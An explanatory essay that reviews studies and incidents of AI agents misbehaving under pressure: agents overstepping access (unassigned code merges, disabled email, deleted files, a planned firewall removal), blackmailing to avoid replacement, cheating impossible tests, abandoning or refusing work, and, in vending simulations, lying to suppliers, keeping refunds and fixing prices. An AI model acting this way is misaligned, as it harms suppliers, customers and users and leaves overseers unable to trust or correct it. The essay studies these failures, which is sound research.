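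This is the closest any of these meltdowns came to misuse of access. The agent planned to remove a safeguard because it believed the safeguard was part of the attack it had imagined. It may well have failed, since it had picked a long-abandoned program that another agent said was wrong for the job, and leaving a test computer without a firewall would not have been a disaster. But an agent with the same false belief and control of a company's network could do real damage while believing it was defending itself.

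The recovery was also less complete than it first seemed. The correction was still in the agent's memory a week later, but AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, another model-written summary, reports that the retraction "didn't hold for long". In November 2026, while working on shared code, the agent merged changes that nobody had assigned to it. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop, and each time it promised to do nothing, but it then acted on a "GO" addressed to another agent. The agent used its access without authorization, but it had misunderstood its role. It was polite and apologetic throughout and showed no sign of crisis.

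Other agents have taken disproportionate actions while calm. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of eleven case studies, describes one that had to protect a secret in an email. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the secret was gone.

Agents abandon tasks more often than they do any of this, and the behavior can spread. In *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, Christine Kozobarich and Ophira Horwitz, two regular viewers with no connection to the project, describe Gemini 2.5 Pro quitting a chess tournament because the helpdesk had told it to use workarounds on the last day. They also report that Claude agents picked up the Gemini agents' belief that the environment was broken and stopped attempting tasks they could do. These are informal notes by enthusiasts, as they say themselves, but they fit what Andon Labs saw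 when its agents wrote to each other.

| Kind of action | Did it occur in a meltdown? | Clearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to outsiders | Yes, mostly in a sandbox, but at least once in public | The plea from a "trapped AI" |
| Abandonment of the work | Yes, in most of the cases | The Sonnet agent's refusal to continue |
| Useless internal notes | Yes | The chief executive agent's notes on the payment crisis |
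| Use of money or credentials | No known payment; one plan to remove a firewall | Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026 |

### If the simulated emails had arrived

The email to the FBI would probably have done the least harm. It reported a $2 charge and said the crime was committed through a vending machine system, so an official would have needed only a minute or two to discard it. Such reports would become a serious burden only if many agents sent them, since each one wastes a person's time.

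The threats to Adrian Everett would have been worse. A real supplier who received a demand for $30,926.50 over a $272.50 order could have shown that the goods had arrived, but the emails would have kept coming every day. He would probably have paid a lawyer or dropped the customer. The planned press release could have hurt him more, because it would have publicly accused him of something he hadn't done.

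A Canadian dispute about a chatbot offers a starting point for working out who would have been responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

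In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Rivers awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

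The decision comes from a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision but still treats it as a reminder that companies are liable for what their AI tools do. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls it an incremental development, since earlier law had dealt with tools that people programmed in advance. An agent that emails strangers on its own initiative differs even more from those tools, because nobody visits a website to get its message. Still, a company that gives an agent an email account in its own name would have trouble arguing that the agent's emails are not the company's.

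Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation. To prove it, a person must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it was negligent in making the statement, that they reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused them a loss. Everett's case would fail on reliance, because he would know he had sent the goods and so would not believe the accusation. He would need some other legal ground, such as harassment or defamation. The Sonnet agent's notice of closure fits better, because a supplier might believe it and cancel a shipment.

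A calm falsehood is more dangerous to the company running the agent than a rant, because people are more likely to believe it. When Lukas Petersson asked one of Andon's agents, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for the latest monthly safety inspection, no such document existed. The agent invented a report, dated 31 July 2025, in which the wiring was compliant and there were no fire hazards. A landlord or insurer could reasonably rely on that report, whereas few people would act on a notice that gives them one second to pay.

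The remaining consequence is that nobody runs the business. The failed Sonnet run ended about $1,740 below the same model's average because the agent sold nothing. In a real shop, food would also spoil and staff would go unpaid. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents now run real businesses, including hiring and supply chains, with no human making decisions. If one of those agents declared its business dead and stopped responding, the loss would depend on how soon a person noticed.

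### Unwanted emails that did reach people

Agents have sent real people a lot of unwanted email, and distress explains very little of it. On Christmas Day 2025, the AI Village's agents had the goal of doing random acts of kindness, and one running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the project's public logs.

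The agent found the address of Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, by opening a version of a public code change that shows its author's email. It needed several computer sessions to fill in the form. About six minutes after reporting that it had found the address, it announced that it had sent the message. It had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum that morning. The log entries are full of exclamation marks and Christmas trees, with no sign of a setback or a crisis. Pike was furious and said so publicly. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious Over This Appreciation Email* quotes the project's later statement that its agents had interpreted the goal as "send hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers".

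Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, responded by changing the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Willison first thought removing their email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for a new one.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025. Most of the emails contained false claims. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also invented most of the addresses.

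The false claims grew in much the same way as the language of a meltdown, but the agents convinced themselves of an imaginary success instead of a disaster like the one the vending machine agents had imagined. The charity Heifer International had turned down a tool the agents had built to check whether people qualify for benefits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and called this "social proof". The agents repeated and embellished the claim over tens of emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1's own notes listed the refusal next to the claim of social proof.

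An agent running a café in Stockholm comes closest to combining alarmed language with real recipients. Andon Labs put the agent, nicknamed Mona, in charge in 2026, while human baristas make the coffee (Brooks, 2026, *The barista is human*, Associated Press). According to Andon, quoted in Willison (2026), when Mona makes a mistake with an order, it often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. Willison objects that experiments like this take time from people who never agreed to take part. The heading is excessive, but this isn't a meltdown, because the emails are about real orders, some of them absurd, such as one for 6,000 napkins, and an urgent request to cancel makes sense.

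The café agent's most serious messages don't seem to have sounded alarmed. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Unlike an "EMERGENCY" email, a polite email in an employee's name gives an official no sign that something is odd.

In the known cases, agents in a meltdown have sent emails, published a plea, given orders to other agents and abandoned their work, generally going as far as their tools allowed. However, the agents that troubled the most real people sounded cheerful, not distressed. The agents in a meltdown did not spend money, which is mildly reassuring, but those cases involved either a few hundred simulated dollars or businesses where a person handled the payments, so they are weak evidence about what an agent that can pay on its own would do.

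## Does apparent distress make an agent more likely to cross a line?

The known cases can't show whether apparent distress makes an agent more likely to cross a line, because an agent that keeps failing may write despairing messages and also cut corners without the despair causing the corner-cutting. To test for a causal link, researchers have to change the apparent emotion while keeping the task the same. In a study published in April 2026, Anthropic did this by altering the internal workings of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

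### How to find "desperate" inside a model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in these numbers that correspond to emotions.

They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories, twelve on each of 100 topics, in which a character felt that emotion. The researchers fed the stories back into the model and recorded the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The pattern for desperation, called a vector, is roughly:

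v(desperate) = average activations in the "desperate" stories − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes whatever the stories share besides the emotion. The researchers also removed the strongest patterns they found in emotionally neutral text.

The vectors passed some sensible checks. The "desperate" vector makes the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". When a user mentioned taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to a dangerous level, even though little else in the message changed.

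Steering means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs:

steered activations = activations + strength × typical length of the activations × v

Here v has a length of 1, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical set of activations. A negative strength subtracts the vector. In an early test, the model's preference for an activity increased when the researchers steered with "blissful" while it read the description, and decreased when they steered with "hostile".

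These results don't show whether Claude feels desperate, as Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly state. They also didn't find a lasting emotional state in the activations. The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including a fictional character's. But the model can draw on earlier text, so an agent whose recent history consists of its own emergency notices could plausibly keep reactivating the same pattern.

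### Blackmail and cheating

In the first experiment on misconduct, Claude played Alex, an AI assistant that handled email at a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace Alex with another system, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, the model chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study. Activation of the "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the executive. The activation returned to normal when the model went back to sending ordinary emails.

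Steering a model toward desperation increased its rate of blackmail, and steering it toward calm reduced the rate. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports a rate of 72% when the researchers steered toward desperation and away from calm, and 0% when they did the opposite.

The other emotions did not all work like desperation. Reducing "nervous" increased blackmail, as did moderate steering with "anger". At high strength, though, "anger" steering led the model to tell the entire company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. This last response is the closest to a meltdown, since it is drastic and does nothing for the agent's own goal. It could still hurt someone, and it would be hard to undo because the whole company would already know.

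The second experiment used programming tasks with impossible requirements. In one, Claude had to write a function that added up a list of numbers within an unachievable time limit. It found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" made cheating more common, from about 5% to about 70% according to secondary accounts, while steering with "calm" made it less common.

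The tone of the responses supports both sides of the argument about meltdowns. Reducing "calm" and increasing "desperate" raised the model's rate of cheating by the same amount. With "calm" reduced, the model cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." With "desperate" increased, its reasoning in some cases read as composed and methodical. People who think meltdowns are harmless can fairly say that the outbursts didn't cause the cheating. But a calm transcript doesn't prove good conduct, and a monitor that looks for alarmed language could miss the cheating altogether.

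### How far to trust the steering results

Steering is artificial, and the researchers choose its strength. The experiments therefore show that the pattern can change what the model does, but not how often the pattern gets that strong in ordinary use. A more basic worry is that any large disturbance might make a model behave badly.

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, have better evidence on that point. They extracted a pattern for pain from 25 open models using a similar method, and had Qwen 2.5 models choose between two buttons. The steered and fine-tuned models chose to delete a user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or their own weights in 51–94% of trials, compared with 0–5% without steering. A vector for fear and random vectors of the same size had much less effect. In the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on factual questions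 stayed at about 69%, so steering hadn't simply broken the model.

The steered models made these choices even when the button offered nothing in return. When the 32-billion-parameter model had to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one, it chose the harmful one 94% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain pattern disrupts how the model avoids harm more than it drives the model to seek relief. If that holds for agents, giving a distressed agent an easy way to get relief might not make it safe. However, the experiments used older models and imaginary buttons.

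Anthropic's blackmail results have two further weaknesses. They come from an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone. The scenario also gives the model a deadline, a threat and a compromising secret, which few email assistants will ever face at once. The cheating experiment is easier to apply to real work, because programmers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete as specified.

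Attempts to repeat the work in other models have so far produced modest support. *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found that the emotion vectors in two small open models also run from unpleasant to pleasant, much as human ratings of emotions do. This is little evidence about how the models behave, and Sofroniew and colleagues considered that arrangement unsurprising. *Gemotions*, an informal replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail test. The model blackmailed in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with added desperation and 82% with added calm. The directions match the original result, but distinguishing 89% from 86% with confidence would take roughly a thousand runs per condition.

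Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, object to calling any of this "functional emotions". In their view, an emotion both interprets a situation and reorganises how a person responds. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the episode ends. They accept that Claude detects emotionally significant situations, but see no evidence that this reorganises how it responds. They also point out that human emotions don't have consistent signatures in the brain, so a single stable vector for fear looks more like the concept of fear than the state of being afraid.

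This is a fair objection to the name, but it matters less for safety. Goldenberg and Gross don't dispute that changing the vectors changed the rate of blackmail. If a representation makes blackmail more likely, the harm to the victim is the same even if it represents only the concept of desperation.

### Distress that comes from the situation

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without steering in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* They had models imagine a scene that would provoke an emotion, such as anger, and then play a gambling game of 100 draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make a net profit.

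On average, the induced emotion had no significant effect on the models' choices. In some settings, though, anger made models less sensitive to penalties or led them to settle on a few decks too early. These results are some evidence against the idea that upset language reliably produces bad decisions. However, the four models in the main experiment were small, and one imagined scene is much milder than weeks of failure in an agent's own records.

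Andon Labs put models under more realistic pressure with its household robot. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) includes a long extract from the run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not get the robot to charge. After every failure, the program sent the same instruction to redock. The model's first replies were sensible, and it suggested that someone check whether the robot had a clear view of the dock. By the 21st loop it was announcing that the system had "ACHIEVED CONSCIOUSNESS AND CHOSEN CHAOS", although the battery reading had not changed from 19%. The repeated instruction resembles the automatic reminders in the FBI run. Apart from failing to dock, the robot did nothing wrong.

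The incident prompted a test of whether a model would misbehave to recharge its battery. The team made it appear that the battery was low and the charger broken, then offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a laptop screen, which showed a confidential document about layoffs. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture. GPT-5 refused, but told the person where the laptop was.

This is very weak evidence about distress. Sharrock and colleagues suspect that Claude did not understand that the document was confidential. GPT-5 gave the location only after the person offered to come and close the laptop, which looks more like gullibility than desperation. Sharrock and colleagues also report no comparison with a fully charged robot, so it is unclear whether the low battery made any difference.

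The experiments on Google's Gemma and Gemini models produced far more distress but little misconduct. Soligo and colleagues mostly saw self-reproach. The exceptions were refusals, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash said it would no longer respond if told only that its answer was wrong. They also found that the emotional responses were more coherent in larger models, and they worry that a more capable model might quietly withhold effort or refuse an instruction that matters for safety.

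The training that made Gemma calmer could have taught it to hide its distress, which would be a serious problem given the Anthropic study's findings. Soligo and colleagues checked for this, and the training seems to have changed more than the model's wording. They found that internal signs of negative emotion had fallen too, even when the model was processing highly frustrated text. Retraining only the later layers, nearer the output, did not work, while retraining a few middle layers worked almost as well as retraining all of them.

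The retraining did not teach the model to recover, though. When the retrained model had to continue a partly written, extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more out of 10 for frustration. That is a significant weakness for agents on long runs, whose input may contain pages of their own frustrated output. It is also unknown whether the calmer Gemma would cheat less or delete fewer files.

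### What happened in real coding sessions

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from the system card, a safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in April 2026. Anthropic examined sessions in which its own staff had used the model as a coding agent. In some, the agent had taken destructive actions without permission, such as overwriting another developer's work, deleting files, or changing a live database when someone had only asked a question about it.

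The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering. Steering with vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take the destructive action more often. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did those for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". In the unsteered transcripts, positive emotion vectors were likewise more active, on average, before a destructive action than before a decision to stop and think, and negative ones were less active.

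The system card also describes what looks like a meltdown. A tool failed to return the output of the agent's commands, and the agent made 847 attempts to work around the problem, including writing the output into file names and sending it through the internet's address system. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose gradually, and the agent wrote code comments such as "This is getting desperate". Finally, it drafted and redrafted an apology. In some other cases, Anthropic saw this kind of activation rise shortly before the model cheated on a task.

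Calm seems to reduce cheating and blackmail in one model and to increase careless destruction in another. These results may be compatible, though nobody has published both tests on the same model, so this explanation is a guess. A push that makes an agent hesitate would help when it is about to delete the wrong files, because it mainly needs to stop and think. The same push wouldn't necessarily help when the agent has an impossible task, because finding a way to cheat often takes thought.

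Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, offers a different explanation. People describe situations in emotional language, so a vector built from stories about desperation may represent something like "few options left and no legitimate way forward". On this account, the signal falls when the model finds a shortcut because its situation has changed, not necessarily because a feeling was relieved. Peiris cites a case in which Mythos Preview was trying to prove something unprovable, and the vectors for "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented its final, incorrect proof.

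Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors in a few sessions where an early version of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic published an analysis of these sessions that used other tools but not the emotion vectors. If the vectors stayed flat during the cover-ups, they would be missing the behavior that matters most.

Steering with desperation did increase cheating, so Peiris goes too far in writing that it changed the tone but not the behaviour. But Peiris's main idea is plausible, and it fits well with the cheating that sounded calm. It also shifts attention from how an agent sounds to whether it still has an honest way to finish its job.

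The direct evidence from agents in real use links destructive actions more to a relaxed state than to a distressed one, but it comes from one company's sessions with an early version of one model. The claim that desperate agents are more likely to blackmail or cheat is an inference from steered models in constructed scenarios. The inference is reasonable because the pattern amplified by steering also rises without it when a model keeps failing. But no experiment has yet measured how much a meltdown changes the chance that an agent takes a harmful outward action.

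### Crossing a line with no sign of distress

Agents also break rules when they show no sign of distress. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) attributes much of this to a conflict between finishing the task and obeying the rules, an explanation that doesn't require emotion. If a harmless request is urgent and the permitted resources run out, the agent starts to treat a fixed rule as negotiable.

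Agents may cross a line even without pressure. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compares eight models in simulated economic settings under three conditions: nobody asked for a violation, the user asked for one, or another character in the simulation pressed for one. When nobody asked, the models broke safety rules in 10.1% to 29.5% of cases. Pressure from another character raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 29.5% to 48.1%, but GPT-5.4's rate was slightly lower under pressure (9.4%) than when nobody asked (11.4%).

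The oddest result is that two of the eight models exceeded a limit on the size of a financial position in 92% and 94% of cases when nobody asked them to, yet none of the eight ever did when the user asked. Perhaps the request drew the models' attention to the rule, and without that reminder they just tried to make money.

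## Are meltdowns disappearing as models improve?

Meltdowns have become hard to find in the vending machine test that made them famous. In the first version, from February 2025, all nine models ended at least one run with less than the $500 they started with. By September 2026, the best model was turning $500 into more than $15,000 on average. But many of the newer agents lie to suppliers or keep money they owe to customers. Two studies of other kinds of work also suggest that long tasks still make agents more erratic.

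### Rising balances, and which test they come from

Andon Labs has replaced its original test with two new ones. In Vending-Bench 2, one agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to TechFeed, which is at least twice as much text as a typical run of the first test.

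Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2. On Andon Labs' leaderboard, the later Claude Opus 5 averages $11,181.87, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,514.70.

The $11,182 figure for Opus 5 comes from Vending-Bench 2, where the agent had no rivals. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) wrongly presents it as the result of a competition in which the agent broke agreements with its rivals. In the Arena, Opus 5 made about $7,000 and came second. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third in that round, with about $3,200.

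Andon Labs tested three more models in September, in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These are the average balances of five models that have taken both tests:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2 (alone) | Arena (with rivals) | Arena round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | July |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | September |
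| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | September |

Arena balances depend on the opposition, so the July and September rounds aren't comparable.

The leaderboard gives a margin for each average, and these margins are too small for the high averages to include an occasional disaster. If one of GPT-6 Astra's five runs had collapsed early and ended with about $500, the other four would have averaged about $19,300. The standard error, the smallest of the usual measures of spread, would then be at least $3,750, but the leaderboard's margin is $1,074. The same arithmetic rules out an early collapse for the next four models, Opus 5, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6.

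That makes 25 runs by leading models without an early collapse, whereas every model in the first test had at least one. This is strong evidence of improvement, but it doesn't prove that early collapses are now very rare. If 11% of runs collapsed early, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 25 runs. The figures also don't count late collapses, such as an agent that earned $12,000 and then broke down in November.

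The closest thing to a meltdown in Andon Labs' reports on the 2026 models is mild. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN". It often left its vending machine mostly empty. It also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership".

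Andon Labs suspects that the agent was thinking too much. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so its context window filled up more often. The program had to compress the history more than twice as often, losing detail each time. The model did much better at a lower setting. Petersson offered a second explanation in a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair: Anthropic had removed a part of the training meant to develop business skills. Both explanations may be true, since even at the lower setting Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7.

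Meltdowns still happen elsewhere, too. The coding agent that made 847 attempts to get around a broken tool ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026.

### Lies, refunds and cartels

Petersson said the results for Opus 4.6 shifted his team's attention from how much the agents earned to how they earned it. The team had not asked the agents to cheat, but an agent that cheats successfully ends the year with more money.

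The most common trick is to invent a better offer. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that rivals had quoted $0.50 to $0.80 for chips, although no such quote existed in the simulation. It also got a 40% discount by claiming to buy exclusively from a supplier when it had bought from others. Opus 4.7, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 invented quotes too. In September, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 calculated entire fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to.

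Refunds are a simpler temptation, because the customer has already paid. Opus 4.6 promised a customer called Bonnie $3.50 and didn't send it. In reasoning that Petersson showed in his talk, it considered lying to her, decided that this was dishonest, decided to ignore her, decided to pay after all, and then reconsidered because "every dollar matters". In its review of the year, the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six Arena runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won.

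Agents in the Arena can also fix prices. Opus 4.6 organized a cartel with all three of its competitors. In July, when the agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by Reece (2026).

Opus 5 broke the most truces, with 11 across all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechRepublic doesn't report how many truces each model made, so Opus 5 may have broken more partly because it made more. At one point, Opus 5 also recognized that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and then proposed that the agents split up products or set minimum prices.

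All of this is strategic misconduct, which requires coherence. To fake a price history, an agent has to do arithmetic and keep its story consistent. The Claude 3.5 agents that threatened suppliers and wrote to the FBI could not even keep track of whether their goods had arrived.

### Not every model cheats

Models' conduct hasn't worsened steadily. When Andon Labs compared GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers. Both models received hundreds of refund requests, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus 4.7 paid none, yet GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena. Its one questionable act was taking part in price cartels, and in five later Arena runs it never accepted an invitation to collude.

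Opus 4.8 was another improvement. Andon Labs found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen in earlier Claude models, and less price-fixing. But in one run the agent still colluded blatantly. It agreed to coordinate prices, raised its own on core drinks by about 34%, and later wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". When it declined to collude, it usually seemed worried about punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity.

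Then Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported a partial step back. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With samples this small, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models had the same underlying rate. Fable 5 also had more chances to collude because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but its emails were more than twice as likely to be about coordination.

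The pattern had changed again by September, when none of the three new models colluded but all three deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

The test's setup makes all of this harder to interpret, because a person playing a board game under the same rules might also bluff. The prompt tells the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximize its bank balance. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, adds that the Arena prompt threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. The agents could report each other to the management, but every report received the same automatic reply and led to no action.

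Some agents also identify their situation as a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". That would be a reasonable excuse if the agent would behave differently with real customers, but Andon Labs can't tell from the simulation whether it would. The excuse also doesn't explain why Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it, since that wouldn't have harmed anyone either. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids whatever misconduct is easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into one test.

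GPT-5.5 received the same prompt and did not keep the refunds, which is the best evidence that the words "whatever it takes" were not enough to cause the misconduct. The prompt probably reveals differences between models that a milder one would hide, so the results are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often an agent would cheat a real supplier.

### Do stronger models melt down more?

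*Beyond pass@1*, the study that supplied the definition of a meltdown, seems to contradict the vending machine results. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, making 23,392 attempts in total. On the longest tasks, which would take a person more than two hours, the detector flagged meltdowns in 19% of attempts by DeepSeek V3 and 13% by MiniMax M2.5, which were among the most capable models in the study. It flagged none in attempts by the six weakest models. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to stronger models trying more complicated strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

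The detector's entropy formula, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over the last five tool calls, suggests a duller explanation. Suppose an agent fixing a bug reads a file, searches the web, edits the file, runs the tests and reads the file again. Two of the five calls went to the reading tool and one each to three others, so:

H = −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4) − 3 × (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.53 + 1.39 = 1.92 bits

The threshold is 1.711 bits, so the detector reports a meltdown if H has risen at all since the previous window, even though a competent programmer works this way.

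Five calls can be divided among tools in only seven ways, so it is easy to see what the threshold does:

| Calls per tool | H (bits) | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | No |
| 4, 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 3, 2 | 0.97 | No |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.37 | No |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.52 | No |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.92 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 | Yes |

In practice, the detector reports a meltdown when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls, after spreading its calls less evenly across tools. The agents had only seven tools, plus an eighth for taking notes in some runs. A capable agent that moves between several of them will set off the detector more often than a weak one that keeps reading files.

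This also undermines the explanation based on ambition. Khanal and colleagues describe strategies that spiral into repeated calls to the same tool with small variations, but repeating a tool lowers the entropy. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, completed only 8.1% of the longest tasks and never triggered the detector on them, so a low meltdown rate is not evidence that a model performs well.

The link between meltdowns and capability is also weaker than it first appears. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3 both completed 79.8% of the longest tasks, but Kimi K2.5 had a meltdown rate of 4%. GLM-4.5 Air, the fourth-strongest model, had no meltdowns.

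Even a perfect detector of disordered tool use would not measure escalation, because it is based on the names of the tools and not on what the agent writes. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened its supplier daily in an orderly sequence of emails. An agent could also jump between tools at random while writing in a calm tone. The attempts in this study were also short, limited to 70 steps, while the FBI email came at message 359.

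Khanal and colleagues also gave the agents a notepad whose contents the program added to every prompt. On the longer tasks, the notepad didn't raise any model's average score, and it lowered the scores of six of the ten. Opus 4.8's dozen overlapping strategy notes look like a bigger version of the same problem.

### A hot mess

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a broader question. When a model fails, does it make the same mistake each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or a different one each time? They divided the error into two parts:

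error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right order for a shop is 100 bottles. One agent orders 130 every time. Its bias is 30 and its variance is 0, so its error is 900 and its incoherence is 0. Another agent orders 70 half of the time and 130 the other half. Its average order is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 900, so its error is also 900 and its incoherence is 1. The first agent has a consistent fault that somebody could find and correct, while the second is unpredictable.

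Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The questions covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance between runs.

The researchers compared attempts at the same question, because harder questions take longer and difficulty could have explained the pattern. When a model thought for longer than usual on a question, its errors were less consistent, but its accuracy was about the same. Longer thinking may not itself cause the incoherence, because when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps when a model's reasoning goes wrong, the model both takes longer and gives more varied answers.

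Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose with model size. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

This result doesn't quite predict more meltdowns, because incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance, and the total error can shrink. If a model's error falls from 100 to 20 while the part due to variance falls from 50 to 15, its incoherence rises from 50% to 75% even though its behavior has become much more predictable. The study also measures differences between runs, not confusion within one, so an agent that had the same breakdown every time would count as coherent.

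Another reason the vending machine misconduct falls outside the study's main results is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers. They warn that bias, meaning consistent rather than random error, could dominate where the stated goal differs from what people want. Vending-Bench has this flaw by design, because its score measures money but not honesty, and a model that refuses every refund is showing bias.

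### Solved, postponed or replaced?

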